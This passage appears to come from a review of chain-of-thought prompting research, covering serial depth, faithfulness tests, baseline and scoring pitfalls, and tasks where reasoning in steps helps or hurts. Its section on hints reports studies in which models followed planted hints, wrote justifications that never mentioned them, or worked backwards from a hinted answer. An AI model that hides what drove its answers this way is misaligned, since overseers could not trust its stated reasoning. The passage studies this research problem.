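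This saving requires a model large enough to hold all the results of a level together, and in one common design the model recomputes the whole sequence in every round. Written chains also have an advantage because sampling tokens makes the computation random. Random trials can estimate how many solutions a problem has even when an exact count would take far too long. Latent reasoning in Xu and Sato's analysis cannot do this because it is deterministic.

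### Errors add up

Each written step is also another chance to make a mistake. If every step is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then all n steps are right with probability

$$p^n$$

With p = 0.99, the chance of getting every step right is about 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.13 for 200. To get all 50 steps right nine times out of ten, a model needs to be about 99.8% accurate at each step.

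The formula is too pessimistic for a model that recovers from its mistakes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then carries on with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. (Accuracy does fall in some very long chains, which matters most for reasoning models.)

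The formula also ignores that a model answering directly still has to get through the same uncertain operations, and may handle them worse. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyse this with a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the previous one and some randomness. The model sees several examples produced by the same process and has to find the most likely final state for a new case. Examples with steps show the whole path instead of only the start and end. The theory assumes that the model counts the outcomes it has seen and picks the most frequent.

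One rule in the experiments adds 1 with a probability of 80% and otherwise subtracts 2. After one step, the more likely outcome leads by 60 percentage points. After two steps, the total is up by 2 in 64% of cases, down by 1 in 32% and down by 4 in 4%, so the lead is only 32 points. The number of exemplars needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so learning from end results takes about 3.5 times as many as learning from single steps. More noise raises the number needed for both methods, but raises it more for direct answers. If the rule adds 1 only 70% of the time, the lead shrinks from 40 points after one step to 7 after two, and the ratio rises to about 33.

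Steps help most in this model when they all follow the same rule, because an example with ten steps then shows the rule ten times. If each step has its own rule, this benefit can disappear. Experiments found the same pattern in language models asked questions such as which city is the third-largest in the second-largest state. Steps helped more when both rankings used population, or both used area, than when one used population and the other used area.

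This theory explains how a model learns a rule from exemplars. Strong recent models gain little from exemplars on familiar mathematics, so the theory probably applies best to unfamiliar tasks. For a long chain of operations that the model already knows how to do, p to the power n is still a better guide than this theory.

### Accuracy at different serial depths

If the serial argument holds in practice, direct answers should get worse as serial depth grows, and answers with steps should hold up. Kurtulush tested this on three small open models. Direct answers could use at most 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH, while chains could run to 2,048. He estimated depth by counting calculations in the GSM8K solutions and equations in the MATH ones. These are the accuracies for Qwen-2.5-32B, in percent:

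| Benchmark | Estimated depth | Problems | Direct answers | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 | +43.7 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 | +41.0 |
| GSM8K | 4–6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 | +73.5 |
| GSM8K | 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 | +85.8 |
| MATH | 1 | 231 | 45.5 | 88.3 | +42.8 |
| MATH | 2–3 | 336 | 31.0 | 88.4 | +57.4 |
| MATH | 4–6 | 175 | 21.7 | 85.1 | +63.4 |
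| MATH | 7 or more | 52 | 15.4 | 82.7 | +67.3 |

As problems require more steps, accuracy falls sharply when the model answers directly but only slightly when it writes out the steps. The slight decline on GSM8K is about what would be expected if errors accumulate from step to step. If each step is correct 97.9% of the time, all five steps of a five-step problem should be correct about 90% of the time, and the model scored 91.5% on problems with four to six steps.

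The model had probably not just memorised the GSM8K answers. When Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers, the model's gain was 59.8 points, compared with 53.9 on the originals.

The results on one-step problems fit this explanation less well. Writing out steps added more than 40 points on these problems, which supposedly had nothing to break up, whereas PaLM 540B in 2022 did equally well on one-operation problems with and without steps. The depth estimates may be too low, since GSM8K problems are supposed to take at least two steps and Kurtulush himself calls the estimates heuristic. The short limit on direct answers may also have hurt models that had learned to show their working.

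The model has 64 layers, yet its accuracy collapsed when it answered directly on problems that took around four steps. If serial depth is the cause, the model learned to do far fewer steps in one pass than its architecture allows.

Kurtulush had also predicted that writing out steps would either have no effect or lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, because he expected both to need little serial work. Instead, accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 4.6 points. The one significant loss was in programming, where steps lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points. He has no explanation for this loss, and it can't be explained by the serial argument.

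His experiment cannot separate serial work from computation in general, because a model that writes steps also gets many more tokens.

### Dots in place of steps

Writing rows of dots instead of reasoning steps did not help in the 2022 experiment. According to Li and colleagues' theory, this is because a dot carries no intermediate result back to the model's first layer.

A row of dots before the answer can also help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained a four-layer transformer on 3SUM, the task of determining whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with the dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps.

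The dots gave the model more room to work in parallel. At each dot's position, it can add two numbers from the list, then look in the next layer for a third that completes the sum. The work at one dot doesn't depend on the result at another, so dots make the computation wider but not deeper. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with dots still cannot solve anything outside TC⁰. Dots can help with 3SUM, but the model needs written-out intermediate steps to solve the five cups problem.

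The model also needed special training to use the dots. It learned to use them from chains that listed all the sums of two numbers, which it could compute in parallel, but not from chains in which each step depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. Training on ordinary text is therefore unlikely to be enough.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing written steps with dots gave a 175-billion-parameter model no benefit on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. This may no longer hold for current models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a report that filler tokens, or repetitions of the problem, can improve recent models' performance at mathematics when they answer without written steps.

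### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the model's answer depends on what it writes. They cut its chains off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the full chain, the rest of the chain probably made no difference.

On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time compared with no chain. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

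In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that owns at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer depended on the written steps. This test and the one that cut the chain short ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order by how much their answers depended on those steps.

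Rewording the chains of thought made almost no difference to accuracy. This counts against the idea that the model's choice of words encoded useful information beyond their plain meaning.

An answer can depend on the chain without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other task except AQuA, yet writing out the steps raised accuracy by only 1 point. The steps sometimes led the model away from a right answer. Answers depended on the chain about equally on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a text, but accuracy rose by 3.8 points on MMLU and fell by 4.7 on HellaSwag.

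The larger model also depended less on the chain. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out steps changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, steps changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions in one pass, which fits the serial argument.

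Still, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model did not use its chain, because it could have reached the same answer with or without it. These experiments also predate reasoning models, which write much longer chains.

### Hints that the chain leaves out

Cutting or corrupting a chain can show that the answer depends on it, but not that the chain includes everything the answer depends on. Barez and colleagues call a chain faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't list every internal calculation.

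Researchers can test whether a model's written steps reveal what influenced its answer by planting a factor whose effect they can measure. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

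Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025, according to the article *Reasoning for No Reason*. They added hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Where the hint had apparently swayed the model, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it.

Newer models have done better on such tests, but the figures are hard to compare. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. The model left the hint out of both its chain and its final answer in only 11.8% of these cases. A reader of only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence more than half the time.

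The measured rate also depends heavily on who or what decides whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), another test of reasoning models, the overall rate was 69.7% by one automatic method and 82.6% by another.

It is also debatable whether omitting a hint makes a chain unfaithful, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not. The paper took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each chain with three dots. If the answer changed, it counted the chain as faithful, since the model had relied on it. But this only measures whether a model relies on its steps, which it can do while still leaving out the hint that shaped them.

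Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4. Lindsey's team traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4.

Experiments that plant a hint in the prompt probably make chains of thought look less faithful than they would on harder problems. A model can copy a hinted option without any serial work, so it has little need for the chain. To follow a ball through thousands of swaps, it has to store the intermediate positions. A model without latent feedback can store them only in the text, so the written steps help produce the answer.

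A chain can raise accuracy even if it is an incomplete account of how the model got its answer. Yet of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning that Barez and colleagues examined, 217 relied on the chain as an account of the model's reasoning. When a model writes code for a computer to run, the written steps are tied more closely to the answer, because running the code produces it.

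## How the gain from chain-of-thought is measured

The gain from chain-of-thought is measured against the model's accuracy when it answers directly. This baseline is the hard part to measure, because a model may write out steps even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, in which case the baseline already includes some of the benefit.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answers. The researchers then ran an experiment to find out how much this matters.

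### Asking for an answer and forcing one

They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Each model answered the questions in three ways:

- With chain-of-thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
- For the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- For the forced baseline, the prompt made the same request, but the researchers also wrote the start of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

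One MATH-500 problem asks what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. When the researchers forced the answer, the model incorrectly wrote 10 × 3/2. With chain-of-thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly.

The researchers averaged each model's results over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that differed in wording and layout. They counted a requested answer as long if it had more than 16 tokens. On average, 43% of requested answers were long on GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Even when a stricter prompt told them not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers about a third of the time.

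The researchers used another language model to check a sample of the answers, and it found at least one reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question. So the models probably reasoned in a little over a quarter of their requested answers on these two benchmarks.

How often models reason despite being told not to also depends on the form of the question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told six models to answer without any reasoning. The models still reasoned visibly in 62% of their answers to open-ended mathematics questions, 5% of those to multiple-choice questions and almost none of those to yes-or-no questions. A baseline made by asking the model not to reason therefore understates the gain more on GSM8K, which is open-ended, than on StrategyQA, which is yes-or-no,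 so the gains on the two are hard to compare.

### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

Ariel and colleagues propose a simple correction. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, R the accuracy of requested answers, and w the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

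$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and therefore

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

In other words, the gain over requested answers is the gain over forced answers times the share of requested answers that are short.

The researchers tried this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought added 2.7 points to the requested answers and 16.0 points to the forced ones. Since 79% of the requested answers were long, the correction gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

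The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. Across the 29 models, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the same models scored 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain-of-thought, so the long answers achieved about 70% of chain-of-thought's gain over forced answers.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers had held this benchmark back until they finished analysing the other benchmarks. Its answers are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained any reasoning. Chain-of-thought also added a median of only 0.7 points, so there was hardly any gain to correct.

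### Which models gain most

Because some models reason unasked much more than others, the choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to gain more. Ariel and colleagues also tested six larger models, and two of them show this clearly on GSM8K (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Model | Requested answers | Forced answers | With steps | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
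|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

The two models gain about the same from chain-of-thought when the baseline is requested answers, with Mistral slightly ahead, but Llama gains 20 points more than Mistral when the baseline is forced answers. Llama's requested answers were long on 41% of the questions, compared with fewer than 1% for Mistral.

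Among the original 29 models, switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five on each benchmark. Some of these pairs had nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines also changed order.

This may explain why researchers disagree about which models benefit. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that chain-of-thought mainly helps large models, while Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that it helps most when a model does not reason unprompted, which is often true of older or smaller models. The second claim is based on requested baselines. On MATH-500, one model's direct answers were 10 points more accurate than another's. Measured against forced answers, it also gained about 11 points more from chain-of-thought, but against requested answers the two models' gains differed by only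 0.3 points.

The forced baseline does not fully confirm the first claim, however. Ariel and colleagues studied eight series of models, with the models in each series differing only in size. On MATH-500, gains rose with size in seven series against requested answers but in only four against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, they rose in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones. Symbolic tasks gained more than language tasks under both baselines, as earlier work had found.

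The original 2022 gains are probably less affected than later ones, because Wei and colleagues' baseline used exemplars that showed only answers, and models tend to copy that format. When Ariel and colleagues added five such exemplars to the requested prompt on GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

The same change made the exemplars look harmful. When the models were free to reason, the exemplars lowered accuracy by 5.7 points because they discouraged reasoning. Under the forced baseline, which already prevented reasoning, the exemplars raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

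### The case for each baseline

The forced baseline comes closer to isolating the effect of written steps and is less sensitive to prompt wording. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the request for a direct answer, 13% of model pairs on GSM8K changed order under the requested baseline, but only 1% did under the forced one.

Starting a model's answer for it may change more than the amount of reasoning. When asked for an answer, one Qwen model wrote a long one for only 4% of MATH-500 questions, yet its score rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the answer was started for it.

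Lei and colleagues found a problem in the other direction when they started the answer for four models but did not cut them off. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by 9 points compared with simply telling the models not to reason. Lost reasoning can't explain that drop, since the models had hardly reasoned on those questions anyway. On open-ended mathematics, accuracy was 51 points lower than when the models answered normally with thinking switched off. But the researchers scored only the first answer box, and some models put their working in it, left it empty or corrected themselves afterwards. The 51-point drop therefore reflects both missing reasoning steps and disrupted answers.

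In Ariel and colleagues' experiment, forcing did less damage. On MATH-500, the typical model's forced answers were as accurate as the short answers it gave to the same questions on request. On GSM8K, they were 3.4 points more accurate.

The main argument for the requested baseline is that it matches how people use models. Someone who already asks Qwen4-Max for short answers to competition problems can expect to gain about 2.7 points by asking for steps, not 16, because the model often works through the problem even when asked for a short answer.

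The forced baseline is better for studying what written steps do, while the requested baseline is better for deciding whether to ask for them. Researchers who use a requested baseline should report how many answers were long, especially now that some flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off.

### Right answers scored as wrong

A gain can also come from how answers are scored. On HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-122B scored 18.8% when asked for a direct answer and 61.6% with chain-of-thought, an apparent gain of 42.8 points. But the model usually left its direct answers out of the box that the prompt required, and strict scoring counted those answers as wrong. When Ariel and colleagues also accepted right answers in the wrong format, the gain fell to 2.9 points. The large gain that Kojima and colleagues reported on StrategyQA probably had a similar cause.

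Formatting can also make chain-of-thought look worse. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), an open competition in linguistic reasoning, 33 teams tried chain-of-thought. It lowered scores on average, and none of the top six teams kept it. This was partly because the reasoning text used up time and made answers harder for a program to extract. When the organisers repaired simple formatting errors in the output of leading models, Claude Opus's score rose from 61.0 to 75.1.

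These errors affect some models more than others. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and checked a rule-based scoring program against a more flexible judge. On open-ended mathematics, the program understated the accuracy of Llama-3 70B by 30.4 points but that of Llama-3 8B by only 5.4. Anyone using the program to compare how much a prompt helps large and small models could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

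Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, reduced this problem by using the same extraction procedure for eight prompting methods. If the program found no answer, it prompted the model again, for at most three attempts in total. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, chain-of-thought added 4.4 points for models not using a built-in reasoning mode. Four other prompts that encouraged reasoning did about as well.

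Research on training has had similar trouble with baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than those models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested untrained one. Chandak and colleagues suspect that some of the training mainly taught models to use the expected answer format.

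### Prompt wording and chance

Scores can change a lot with the wording of a prompt, but some of this change comes from how the answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, but only 0.5 points when a language model judged the written answers instead.

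Chance is a bigger problem on small benchmarks. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME and two other mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest benchmarks. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeats every combination of method and model 30 times.

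Comparing two methods question by question also helps, because some questions are hard for both and pairing the results removes that shared variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 points. By pairing results and averaging repeated answers, researchers can measure the difference between two models with a standard error of only 1 or 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends both techniques.

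### Comparing methods at equal cost

Even after a researcher controls for all of this, a complicated method may beat a single chain of thought only because it uses more computation. In Self-Refine, for example, a model answers a question, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer. The first answer and three rounds of revision take seven calls to the model, so the compute-matched comparison is a vote among seven independent attempts.

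In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued for such comparisons and preferred to measure the budget in tokens rather than calls or money. The choice matters because calls vary in length, and providers may charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. In a debate between several copies of a model, each copy reads what the others wrote, so counting only the written tokens understates the debate's token use.

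Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched token use more closely. Mirzaei generated 16 chains of thought for each question and plotted the accuracy of a vote among one to 16 chains against the number of tokens written. Mirzaei then compared seven methods with the accuracy on this curve at the same number of tokens, and none reliably exceeded it.

Chain-of-thought itself is rarely compared with forced answers that use the same total number of tokens. In the example about dividing by 2/3, the chain took 218 tokens and the forced answer 12, so the chain's tokens would have been enough for 18 forced answers. A vote among those 18 would still be wrong if the model's most common forced answer was wrong, but comparing the chain with only one forced answer doesn't test whether the vote would be right.

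### Questions to ask about a reported gain

1. How did the researchers get the direct answers, and how many of those answers contained reasoning?
2. Did the scoring accept right answers in an unexpected format, and did it treat both methods alike?
3. How many questions and repeated runs is the gain based on, and is it clearly larger than the error?
4. Does the gain hold up when the prompt is worded differently?
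5. How many tokens did each method use, and how well did a simpler method do with the same number?

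## Which kinds of question gain, which do not, and which lose

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, found that chain-of-thought prompting produces large gains in mathematics and logic, and little or no gain on most other questions. They analyzed other researchers' published results and then ran their own experiments. After the method became known for its results on arithmetic, many researchers had come to expect that it would help with almost any question that takes reasoning.

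### What 110 papers reported

Sprague and colleagues reviewed all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, which gave 1,218 comparisons. The mean gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% with direct answers.

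The researchers do not count that last 0.7 points as a success, because the comparisons were not compute-matched.

Most of the ten largest gains outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic came from tasks with some hidden calculation or deduction. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, which consists mainly of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical problems. Its Navigate task, for example, mostly requires the model to count steps in each direction, though it looks like a test of spatial sense. A few results did not fit this pattern, including gains when researchers asked models to state their confidence.

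Models reason without being asked most often on open-ended mathematics, so the true gap between mathematics and other kinds of question is probably wider than these averages indicate.

### Twenty benchmarks and an equals sign

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks. They checked that the "direct" outputs gave the answer early, and they adapted the scoring program to each model and benchmark so it could read nearly all outputs. Formatting errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of what they found.

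Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made almost no difference on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and everyday language, and changing the answer format had little effect on this result. Asking models to plan a long free-form reply before writing it improved the replies only slightly.

Thirteen of the benchmarks covered knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning. With 14 models, that gives 182 benchmark-model pairs, of which 59 showed a significant gain after a strict correction for multiple tests. Twenty-six of those gains were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on StrategyQA improved for 10 of the 14 models.

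To find out which MMLU questions produced the gain, the researchers split them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the others, direct answers were about as accurate as step-by-step answers.

An equals sign in the output means that the model found something to calculate. This helps explain where the gain comes from, but it is less useful for predicting which questions will gain, because the sign appears only once the model has written its steps. Among the questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when steps would help.

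### Borderline cases

Sprague and colleagues call a question symbolic if it maps naturally onto a formal system that people agree on, such as arithmetic or logic. "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river someone could fill an upright cup is not, because people have no agreed system for working out the answer (a waterfall).

Many questions fall in between, and they show which part of the definition matters.

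- MuSR includes murder mysteries in which the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is simple logic, but deciding whether a story gives someone a motive takes commonsense. Steps helped moderately.
- MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts in sequence. Its questions have a clear multi-step structure, yet steps brought no overall improvement.
- The moral scenarios in MMLU ask for a judgement on two unrelated situations at once, and each option gives a pair of verdicts. These questions gained a lot in the published literature, probably because the model could settle one situation at a time and then match the pair.

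A question can take several steps and still gain nothing if each step is easy once the model knows the facts. Sprague and colleagues tested this directly by separating planning from execution. In one of their problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means setting up the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40.

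The researchers had models write a plan as a computer program or a set of logical statements, then either answer at once or work through the plan step by step. On many benchmarks and models, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, although an outside solver usually executed the plan better than the model did. This agrees with the serial argument, since each step of execution has to use earlier results.

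### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Reasoning in steps lowers accuracy on some tasks. To find such tasks, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, picked six kinds of task from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and adapted one study of each kind for language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models they tested. The third row instead shows how many passes through a list the model needed to learn it, so lower is better there.

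| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with steps | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | 87.5 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Face recognition | 64.0 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| Rules with exceptions (passes) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Logical inconsistency | 53.2 | 93.9 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Tilting cups | 38 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Choosing an apartment (clearest cases) | 80 | 87 | 72 | 84 |

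In the artificial grammar task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 of these strings and must decide whether a new one follows the same rules. Half of the new strings do, and the other half have one letter changed. People can often tell the difference without being able to explain how. Reasoning step by step lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about the same with both prompts.

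The paper is best known for a drop of 36.3 points on this task, but that figure compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the models rather than from written steps. The sample was also easier for GPT-4o than the full set of 4,400 problems, on which it scored 87.5% answering directly. With written steps, GPT-4o's score on the full set fell by 23.1 points, which is still a very large drop for a task on which guessing scores 50%.

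In the face recognition task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all matched in hair, eye colour, age group and other listed features. All six models did worse when they reasoned step by step, though for one the difference could have been chance. Two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing because they often replied that all the pictures showed the same person, so their results are weak evidence about reasoning. The larger drops in the stronger models are better evidence. A version with yes-or-no answers produced similar drops, so the models had not simply lost track of the order of the pictures.

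The third task was to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature gave the right group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. The model was told the correct group after each guess, and all earlier vehicles and answers stayed in its prompt. Answering directly, GPT-4o had usually learned the whole list by the second or third pass. When it reasoned step by step, it settled at about eight out of ten, the score from following that one feature and ignoring the exceptions.

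### Where the comparison with people breaks down

On the other three tasks, models did not consistently do worse when they reasoned step by step, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between models and people.

In a study of people with no training in logic, participants got worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other after they tried to explain how both could be true. Language models, however, have been trained on a great deal of text about logic. On the same task, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by about 40 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by about 26, but lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by a few points.

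In the cup task, people judge how far a glass can tilt before it spills more accurately when they imagine the movement than when they describe it. Models have no experience of moving a cup, so they lack the intuition that describing the movement disrupts in people. All five models scored between 31% and 42% with either prompt, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The apartment task overloads human memory. In the original study, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds each, and chose better after a distraction than after careful thought. A model can look back at every statement, so it can add up the good and bad points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% when the apartments were close in quality, mainly because it often failed to give an answer after its reasoning.

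Human failures were still a good guide to where steps harm models. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' experiments. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the larger set, and none had an average loss as large as that of their own 50 results. This does not mean that models and people fail for the same reason, nor do Liu and colleagues claim so.

### Finding a rule and following one

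An artificial grammar is a formal system, so the grammar task should count as symbolic by Sprague and colleagues' definition, yet reasoning step by step made models much worse at it. The task differs from arithmetic in that the model must work out the rules from examples instead of applying rules it has already learned.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers nine benchmarks of this second sort. Each prompt gave exemplars, which were pairs of inputs and outputs without reasoning, and the model had to apply the hidden rule behind them to a new input. The rule might be a transformation of a grid or a list of numbers. Averaged over 16 models, direct answers scored about 30% and chain-of-thought about 25%, a gap of 5.1 points. The relative gap was largest on grids and other symbolic patterns, and it widened with more exemplars.

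Zheng and colleagues ran several experiments on a smaller set of models that helped explain the loss. They first tested whether the chain lowered accuracy simply by separating the exemplars from the answer. The models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer, so distance matters. But on two benchmarks the models did better after filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so something in the reasoning also lowered accuracy.

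Next, they moved the models' written reasoning in front of the exemplars and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below that of ordinary direct answers. This is evidence that the loss is not just due to format, because the models gave their final answers in the same way in both conditions.

When the two steps of the task were tested separately, models were worse at working out the rule from examples than at applying the correct rule once they had it. On MiniSCAN, a small translation task with an invented language, they did both correctly only 5.3% of the time, yet chain-of-thought reached 16.7% accuracy. So in many cases the model wrote down a wrong rule and still gave the right answer.

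The model seems to have picked up the pattern without being able to state it. Among the questions that models answered correctly when reasoning in steps, Zheng and colleagues counted those where the stated rule was wrong but a direct answer was right, and those where the rule was right but a direct answer was wrong. The first group was 3.6 times as large as the second on MiniSCAN and 7.5 times as large on a task with lists of numbers.

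Early reasoning models, which can propose a rule, test it and try another, did not overcome the problem. On three of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, and two other reasoning models scored 13.5% and 18.7%. Four ordinary models answering directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary models.

### Legal questions

In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) tested nine models, most of them small. Writing out reasoning steps raised average accuracy by 8.5 points when the models had to decide whether a contract clause supported a statement. It lowered average accuracy by 16.0 points on CaseHOLD, where the model reads part of a court opinion and picks which of five legal rulings a missing citation stood for.

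Much of these opposite effects on two kinds of legal reasoning probably comes from the format of the answers. One model, Nemotron-9B, gained more than 40 points on the contract task because its direct answers were often unreadable. Without that model, the average gain is 4.0 points. Two other models account for nearly all of that gain, and the remaining six gained only 0.3 points on average.

The CaseHOLD result has a different problem, which is that the scoring program took the first letter from A to E that it found. A model that discussed option A before choosing option D could therefore be marked as having answered A. Vaddi also limited the chains to 512 tokens, so some may have ended before they reached a conclusion. The program would still have found a letter in many of them, so the low rate of unreadable answers does not show that the scoring was reliable.

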